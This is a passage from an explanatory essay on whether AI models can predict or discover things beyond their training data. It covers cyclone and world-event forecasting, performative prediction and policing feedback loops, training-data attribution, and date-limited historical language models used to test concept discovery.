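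AI forecasts of cyclones have also improved since that experiment. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that in 2025 the ensemble model FGN forecast storms' positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones, but still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that another system, WeatherNext Cyclones, predicts cyclones' strength better than a specialised physics-based model does. This system also learns from a dedicated database of past cyclones. Adding examples of strong storms is a good way to improve a model that needs them, but it doesn't test whether the model could forecast such storms without those examples.

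### Building in the laws of physics

A quadratic fitted to points on y = x² extrapolated correctly because it had the right form. Physical laws might help weather models extrapolate in the same way, depending on which laws are used and where they enter the model. Sun and colleagues checked whether forecasts kept the balance between the forces that pull air towards a cyclone's centre and those that push it outwards. The forecasts violated this balance near the centre whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones, so the researchers doubt that enforcing it would have fixed the failure.

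Hybrid models give physics a larger role. NeuralGCM, for example, uses conventional equations for large-scale air movement and a neural network for other processes. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes earlier tests in which researchers warmed the sea surface in the model. At 1 and 2 degrees of warming, NeuralGCM reproduced several effects that physics-based models predict, but at 4 degrees its results diverged from theirs. The equations extended the range of conditions the model could handle, but it still depended partly on what the network had learned.

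Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FAST-ML*, put a network inside a simple physical model of a hurricane. The network estimates how much the surrounding winds and dry air will hold the storm back, and physical equations then determine its strength. This reduced the error of 60-hour forecasts by about 31% compared with the original physical model, and nearly halved the rate of false alarms for very fast strengthening. After training on Atlantic storms, the system did well on selected storms in the eastern Pacific, another successful transfer between oceans. The researchers didn't remove the strongest storms from training, so the result doesn't test whether the system can extrapolate to stronger storms than those it was trained on.

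Messori and colleagues found in their review that combining AI with physics-based forecasts produced some of the largest and most consistent improvements. Many of these systems simply use AI to correct a conventional forecast. Messori and colleagues say that adding physical constraints to AI models, as a way to forecast events outside the training data, remains largely untested.

### Questions about world events

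Nobody has equations for elections or wars. Researchers therefore compare language models with people by asking both for probabilities and waiting to see what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

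The strongest human comparison is with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due. At its launch, superforecasters did better than the best language models. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives the superforecasters' score as 0.096 and the general public's as 0.121, where lower is better. The models scored about 0.122 when they could see a human crowd's forecasts on some questions and 0.136 when they couldn't. A year earlier, GPT-4 had not done significantly better than always answering 50%.

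In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a system built on language models had closed the gap with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system was less accurate than the consensus on busy prediction markets, where people bet on events. Today's models are considerably stronger than the ones the system used.

Much of the improvement comes from current news. A language model's training text may end in January, but a search tool can give it an article from this morning. *AIA Forecaster* notes that the news a model receives has a very large effect on its accuracy. The model can then combine general knowledge from its training data, such as how often events of a certain kind happen, with details of the case from the news.

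Suppose a model has learned that central banks cut interest rates at about 20% of their meetings. Those are odds of 1 to 4. It then reads that a governor has hinted at a cut, and such hints are six times as common before a cut as before other decisions. The new odds are

(1 / 4) × 6 = 6 / 4

or a 60% chance. The forecast has changed a great deal, although the parameters have not.

News also describes the past, even if only the past few hours, so the claim that forecasts depend on past data still holds. But human forecasters have nothing more recent to go on. A model given current news is not limited to projecting its training data, because it can apply general knowledge to a situation that arose after its training ended.

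Good average scores don't show how well models foresee unprecedented events. If one of 100 unlikely events happens, a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance gets a Brier score of about 0.010. One who gave the event that happened a 30% chance, and the rest 1%, gets a better score of 0.005. That difference is only a fifth of the gap between superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench, though the second forecaster gave a far better warning. To find out whether models' forecasts resemble the past too closely, researchers would have to score surprises separately, as they do with record-breaking weather, while still counting false alarms.

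### How a life will turn out

More powerful methods may not help much if the data leave out what determines the outcome. The best-known test of this for people is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. It used a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child. Researchers received data up to the child's ninth year and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes how 160 teams submitted predictions, which the organisers checked against hidden answers.

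The measure of success was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. Complex methods did little better than a simple formula with four pieces of information. To see how small 0.05 is, take eviction, which affected about 6% of families in the training data. Giving every family a 6% chance has an average squared error of 0.0564. An R² of 0.05 lowers this only to 0.0536.

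Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to understand why life outcomes were so hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). Two families can look alike in a survey and still live very differently, for example because one has a relative nearby who helps with homework and the survey didn't ask about it. Later events, such as an employer closing the year after the survey, can also affect outcomes. Neither a better algorithm nor a person working from the same data can recover information that the data don't contain.

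Better data can improve forecasts about people. *Large language models predict cognition and education* analysed essays that people born in Britain in 1958 wrote at age 11. The essays predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as genes or expert assessments did, or better, presumably because they contained information that standard surveys miss. However, the school system has changed since 1969, so the same relationships may not hold now. A long essay might also show a child's vocabulary but not whether the family will face eviction.

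These limits are a reason not to trust predictions about individuals too much. They don't support the claim that AI is especially tied to its training data, since human experts also struggle with such predictions.

### When a prediction changes the data

A forecast about a person often affects that person, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect performative prediction in 2020. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review, defines it as a causal influence of predictions on the thing they predict. A forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers elsewhere and turn out wrong, while a forecast that a bank will fail may cause the withdrawals that make it fail.

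In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source, D, and training looks for parameters θ with a low average loss on D. With performative prediction, using the model changes the source, so the relevant quantity is

the average loss of θ on D(θ)

where D(θ) is the source of data after people start using the model with parameters θ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which developers train a model, its use shifts the data, and they train it again.

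*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that a bank's prediction about a client helps set the client's interest rate, which then changes the client's finances. Suppose 5% of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no defaults, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a point to the default rate. If the bank starts by predicting 20% for everyone, 15% default (5 + 10). It retrains and predicts 15%, and 12.5% default. The next default rate is 11.25%, and the rate eventually settles at 10%.

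At that point the prediction is exactly right: the bank predicts that 10% will default, and 10% do. Yet half of those defaults happen because of the rates the bank charges in response to its own prediction, so accuracy can hide this harm. The prediction also doesn't distinguish one borrower from another. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that predictions can match outcomes perfectly while explaining none of the variation among people.

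### Two districts with the same crime rate

In policing, predictions can also affect which crimes the police record, even if they don't affect how many occur. Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, each with 100 crimes a month. For historical reasons, the police have 60 crimes on record in A and 40 in B. A model predicts more crime in whichever district has more on record, and the police send that district 8 of their 10 patrols. Each patrol finds 5 crimes a month in either district.

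| Round | Patrols in A and B | New crimes on record | Total on record | A's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 8 and 2 | 40 and 10 | 100 and 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 8 and 2 | 40 and 10 | 140 and 60 | 70% |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 40 and 10 | 180 and 70 | 72% |

District A's share of recorded crime keeps rising towards 80%, although the districts have the same amount of crime. Dividing the patrols in proportion to recorded crime would prevent the rise but not correct the error. District A would get 6 patrols and 30 new recorded crimes, and district B would get 4 and 20, so district A's share would stay at 60%.

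In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues prove that such loops arise in a mathematical model of predictive policing. They also find that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't end it. In the example, if residents of each district report another 20 crimes a month, A's share rises towards 67% instead of 80% but never returns to 50%.

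The decision claim can therefore hold even where the pattern claim fails. Suppose the city had a model that reasons perfectly and can handle any new problem. If the police used it to predict how many crimes they will record next month under the current patrols, it would correctly predict 40 and 10. If they kept sending patrols wherever the number is higher, nothing would change. Better reasoning would help only if someone asked a better question, such as how many crimes each patrol finds. The answer is 5 in both districts, so they are equally dangerous. Ensign and colleagues similarly stop the loop by changing the data that enter the system, not the prediction algorithm.

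Similar loops can occur in hiring. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes how a tool trained on a company's past choices can recommend the same kinds of people, whose careers then become training data for the next version.

### Compared with what?

A police chief who sends officers wherever they made the most arrests last year creates the same loop without AI, and so does a manager who hires people like the current staff. The mathematics shows that predictions can lock in past practice, but not that they do so more than human judgement would.

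To test the decision claim, a large police force could use a model to assign patrols in a randomly chosen half of its areas and let commanders decide in the rest. After a year, researchers could compare how far each group had moved from its old pattern. They would need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims. A bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects. If many of them repay, the model has been excluding good customers, and their records would help correct it.

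The main reply to the decision claim is that people often want a forecast so that they can change what happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a disease in time to prevent it. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model correctly forecast a path towards the western Florida Panhandle. An accurate forecast can't move a storm, but it gives the right people time to leave, so a model trained on past storms can help residents avoid the harm those storms caused.

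The same prediction about a person can also lead to opposite decisions. A landlord might turn a family away because of a high predicted risk of eviction, while a city might respond to the same prediction by offering help with the rent. A prediction of the likely future can help people choose an unlikely one, which Vallor argues they can do.

But helpful decisions also change the data. Suppose a model flags 100 families, 30 of whom would lose their homes without help, and rent support reduces this to 10. If the city retrains the model without recording who received support, the model will learn that such families have a 10% risk. The city may then stop helping them, and evictions will go back up to 30. To avoid this, the city has to record what it did about each prediction as well as what happened next.

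## Tests that control what the model has seen

An impressive answer is weak evidence that a model produced a new idea if the answer may have been in its training data. Keeping test questions secret reduces this risk, but it doesn't show where an answer came from. Researchers who have the training data can trace an answer by searching the data for its sources. They can also train a date-limited model, using only text written before a chosen date, and test whether it produces ideas that first appeared after that date.

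### Looking for the same words

In *How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?* (2023), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues had several models, including GPT-2, continue passages of text, then checked which word sequences in the continuations also appeared in the training data. They did the same for human-written text as a baseline, because almost any two-word sequence already appears somewhere in a large collection. Short sequences were new less often in the models' text than in the human text, but longer sequences and whole sentence structures were new at least as often. GPT-2 also sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words from its training data.

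*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) made such searches practical for training sets of trillions of tokens. The tool uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the software compares it with the middle entry, discards half the list and repeats, so searching four trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons. The tool then shows the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data.

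*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a 32-billion-parameter model that made moral judgements in several languages. Little of the model's output matched its training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in its intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The last figure means little by itself, because a decision can be a single word.

Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. A programmer can rename every variable in a program without changing what it does, but each new name interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing tool at finding the source of such code when the passage was longer than 15 tokens. Exact matching would also miss a translated or paraphrased idea. Finding no match is therefore poor evidence that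 an idea is new, though a long match is good evidence that the model copied the words.

### Which documents shaped an answer

Influence functions estimate the effect of a document instead of comparing its words with the answer. The aim is to find out how much worse the model would predict an answer if that document had been missing from training. Retraining the model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers use an approximation:

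change in loss on the answer ≈ (gradient for the answer × H⁻¹ × gradient for the document) / n

A gradient lists how the loss on a text would change with a small increase in each parameter. H describes how the average training loss curves around the model's final parameters, and n is the number of training documents.

Suppose a model has one parameter and always predicts that number. It trains on 100 numbers that average 5, and its loss is half the squared error, so training sets the parameter to 5. H is then 1, and the gradient for a number z is 5 − z. To estimate how much a 9 in the training data helps the model predict 8, we calculate (−3) × (−4) / 100 = 0.12. If we remove the 9 and retrain, the average falls to about 4.96 and the loss on 8 rises by 0.122, close to the estimate. For a 2 in the training data, the estimate is −0.09, which means the model would predict 8 slightly better without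 it.

The approximation is much less reliable for a language model. H would have a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to simplify it, and training rarely stops at the exact minimum that the formula assumes.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked five million training documents by their influence on the models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the fact. For simple mathematical problems, they seldom contained the answer but often showed a procedure, such as a formula or code for finding the slope of a line. The same documents tended to influence the answers to different problems of the same type. This suggests that the models had learned methods they could apply to new numbers,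 which is evidence against the pattern claim. It is not evidence against the concept claim, because people had already written down the methods.

The method also often misses relevant documents in the factual results. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that documents supporting the fact were among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. They also object that earlier studies of this kind never checked whether high-scoring documents were really the source of the model's knowledge.

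To test whether influence functions can find the texts a model learned from, researchers trained small models in pairs. One model in each pair saw all the data, while the other saw everything except sentences with a certain property, such as containing reflexive pronouns. If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it had evidently learned this from the sentences withheld from the second, and a good tracing method should pick them out. On average, the texts that influence functions picked out were relevant, but they didn't always have the property.

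*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes a similar result for facts, where an influential text can make an answer more likely without stating it. For example, a list of European capitals that omits Warsaw might still help a model learn what sort of word completes "The capital of Poland is". The paper also describes other tracing studies that, like the work of Ruis and colleagues, contrast knowledge that resembles memorisation with reasoning that resembles generalisation. These studies give the contrast some independent support, although the rankings behind it are imprecise.

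Scoring documents one at a time can also understate the influence of repeated information. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because nine remain. Each can get a low score even though the model learned the fact from them together.

Even perfectly tracing an answer to its sources in the training data would not show whether the idea was new. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune would trace back to Newton's theory and observations of Uranus, and so would a bad prediction by someone who had read the same books. Specialists would still have to judge what the model added.

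### Taking examples away

Removing examples gives stronger evidence because it tests what a model can do without them. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data. Models still learned that such phrases are acceptable, with help from related phrases that remained in the data.

Changing the data can also affect how often a model makes discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and changes to DNA that would produce a given activity. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a target from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared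 only once.

The explanation starts with the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule under which, if 30 of 100 observations are of things seen only once, the next observation has about a 30% chance of being something unseen. A model whose probabilities match its source should therefore give about 30% of its probability to statements it has never seen, and some of these will be false. If half of the plausible unseen statements are true, the model will make one discovery, meaning a true unseen statement, for every false one, and discoveries can make up at most about 15% of its output. If only one in ten is true, it will make nine false statements for every discovery.

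The results give a reason to expect that models that discover more will make more mistakes. They also show that models can find answers that are newer than their training data. But a new formula for a material is a new fact within existing chemistry, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can form a new concept.

### Three models from the past

A date-limited model applies the same idea to a whole period, by removing everything written after a certain date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie-1930, which learned from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM, mostly from books in Harvard's library. They also compared several such models on a test of easy school science questions, usually with four possible answers:

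| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Tokens of text | Science questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% |

Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size, scored 77.4%.

Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

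Talkie's best-known test is writing programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991. The researchers showed a few Python functions to models trained only on text from before 1931, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. These models did far worse than modern ones, but they improved steadily with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encodes messages by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the function that decodes them.

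Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the solution only required changing one plus sign in the example to a minus sign. A program that copied the example and tried small edits might also find it within 100 attempts. Solving many problems that need different changes, each on the first attempt, would be much better evidence.

### Surprise at the future

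To check that a model's knowledge really stops at its cutoff, researchers measure how well it predicts descriptions of events from different years. They use

bits per byte = total penalty / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

where the penalty is the same one that the model tries to reduce in training. A 100-byte description with a total penalty of 83 scores about 1.2. Dividing by length in bytes makes the scores comparable between models that split text into different tokens.

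Levine and colleagues measured how well a 13-billion-parameter model trained on pre-1931 text predicted nearly 5,000 descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Its prediction error rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Prediction error rose for TypewriterLM and the other historical models on events after their training cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's error stayed fairly flat.

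Surprise can also rise for other reasons, since later events involve new words and topics. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests this with a language model trained on classical Chinese from before 1840. The model's surprise rose as the histories it was given passed that date, but so did the surprise of other models of older text, including one whose training collection contained one of the histories. So we'd expect a rise like Talkie's from a working cutoff, but it doesn't prove that no later text got into the training data.

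Asking a model for facts is a more direct way to check for leaks. Luo and colleagues asked historical models about 1,744 events and when they happened. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff is a sign that later text leaked into its training data, although the model could occasionally guess the year.

### Leaks and thin archives

Talkie fails that kind of check because it names Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and gives some accurate details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Later text can leak into the training data when an old book has a modern introduction or a library record gives the wrong date. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their data, but they accept that some leaks probably remain.

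Later text can also enter after the main training. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to grade Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version of Talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a modern chatbot. To avoid such influence, Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's practice answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of common words. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that researchers must check the finished system for leaks as well as the base model. They add that asking a modern model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later events.

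Even without leaks, old text is hard to learn from because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages and can make many errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts.

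These weaknesses matter most when a model has to write freely. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Talkie was the best of the open models tested at giving high probability to answers from the period, and it clearly beat its modern twin. But when models had to write their own answers, the historical ones couldn't compete with commercial models. A model that has trouble writing a plausible paragraph from 1900 is unlikely to write a new theory of physics, whether or not it can form concepts.

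### Hassabis's question

According to Levine and colleagues, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked whether a model trained on data up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

This is a good test of the concept claim because a pattern that had worked before led to the wrong answer. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. He suggested that unseen matter near the Sun was responsible, much as an unseen planet had caused the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Astronomers searched for this matter without success. General relativity accounts for the difference, about 43 arcseconds a century, without any extra matter.

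A 1911 cutoff gives the model a good start, however. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and by 1907 he had the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same. In a 1911 paper, he used this idea to calculate that the Sun bends passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory of general relativity gives about 1.75. A model trained on that paper could repeat the first number, but to get the second it would have to do most of the remaining work on the theory.

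None of the three models is well suited to the question. Talkie's data extend 15 years past the discovery. TypewriterLM's cutoff is about right, but its data are in English. Einstein wrote in German, and much of the mathematics he needed was in German, French or Italian. Papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text.

GPT-1900's maker has tried something similar with earlier discoveries. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was trained by reinforcement learning to reason about why nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain certain experimental results. These include the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the spectrum of light from hot objects. Its physics score is 0.58, and the maker describes a later version as the best.

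That score is weak evidence of discovery. The questions tell the model which experiments contradict the old theory, which is a large hint. The maker also chose this version because it had the highest test score during training, which favours lucky results. And in reinforcement learning, any grader who knows the modern answer passes on a little of that knowledge with every reward.

The training data raise doubts too. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900. The card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which the maker calls the foundation for the physics models, lists further training on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck explained the spectrum of hot objects in December 1900 by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts, so those texts may contain the answer to one of the questions. The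 maker has since built a stricter series that uses only text from before 1900. The training data for a sister model, *GPT-1905*, include Planck's early work but stop just before special relativity.

### Disguising a discovery

Modern models' training data includes text about Einstein, so tests based on historical discoveries have to hide which discovery is involved. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports such a test on an open model with 20 billion parameters. For each of five scientific disputes, three historical and two invented, the model had to say which of two proposals reinterpreted the existing theory, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers used the real names in some trials and replaced every name with a meaningless label in others. They also tried leaving out the statistics on how well each proposal fitted the data.

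| Dispute | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that the model behaved on these disputes as though it was recalling the answer rather than judging the proposals. They think the disguise failed to hide relativity because its algebra, which includes 1/√(1 − v²), is recognisable under any labels.

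The invented disputes are a problem for this explanation. The model couldn't have read about them, yet it got 83% right with ordinary names and only 25% with meaningless labels. That 58-point drop is larger than the 25-point drop on the historical disputes, where its average fell from 89% to 64%. Names must therefore have helped in some way besides identifying a famous episode. For instance, a reader can infer from the word "dust", but not from a meaningless label, that something blocks light. A human physicist might also do badly without that information.

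The test is also small, with 12 repeats of each dispute, and the model chose between proposals that someone else had written. It is a good warning that success on a named historical discovery may come from memory, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model could make the discovery itself.

### What a fair test would need

A convincing version of Hassabis's test needs at least two models of the same size and design, trained on the same kinds of sources in several languages. One model's training data would run through the end of 1911 and the other's to about 1925. The later model should be able to explain general relativity and calculate with it. If it can't, the earlier model's failure would show only that models of this kind are too weak. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a date-limited one only in its cutoff, so researchers would have to train this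 pair specially.

The training data should be open, so that critics can search them for leaks. Searching for exact phrases, such as "general relativity", would find the obvious ones. To find paraphrases, critics could question the model about events after 1911 and trace its answers to documents in the training data. If they found a suspicious document, the researchers could remove it, retrain the model and repeat the test.

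The experimenters know the answer, so they have to control what they give away. One way is to fix a series of prompts in advance and report the results at each level:

| Level | What the prompt adds |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | A request to find and solve the most serious problems in physics |
| 1 | The conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and special relativity's speed limit |
| 2 | The suggestion that the link between gravity and acceleration is the key |
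| 3 | The suggestion that space and time might be curved |

Success at level 0 or 1 would be impressive, but at level 3 the experimenters have supplied the central concept and the model only has to develop it.

Experimenters can also leak information by choosing among the model's answers. If they generate 1,024 theories and pick the right one because they recognise it, they contribute up to 10 bits, as much as answering ten yes-or-no questions for the model. The model should therefore choose one answer itself, using only what a physicist in 1911 could have checked.

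The test should also include problems that the old theory can solve. For a model trained on text up to 1845, the right response to the irregular orbit of Uranus is to propose an undiscovered planet. A model that always proposes a new theory would get Mercury right but Uranus wrong. Other problems should start from a conflict within a theory instead of a surprising measurement. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives the example of colour, a property physicists assigned to quarks because a known particle would otherwise have broken a rule of quantum theory.

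Judges should score the answers without knowing where they came from, and the answers should include failed theories from the period. In 1913, for example, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity but predicted that gravity doesn't bend light. His idea was new but wrong, so judges should give separate marks for changing a rule of the old physics and for getting correct results. A theory that gives both 43 arcseconds for Mercury and 1.75 for starlight, with no number adjusted to fit either, is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

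If a model passed at level 0 or 1 and nobody could find a leak, the claim that AI can't form new concepts would be false. Critics could still say that the model had combined geometry with physics, but Einstein did the same, and the result changed what physicists meant by gravity.

Failure would be harder to interpret. If 1,000 independent attempts all failed, the chance of success on each attempt would probably be below 0.3%. But thousands of physicists could read the same journals, and hardly any came close to general relativity, so a human test group would probably fail too. Failure would be more informative if the test covered dozens of smaller concepts that several people had discovered independently. If the earlier models solved ordinary problems of their time and developed each new concept once someone suggested it, but never proposed one themselves, that would be strong evidence for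 the concept claim about models of that kind.
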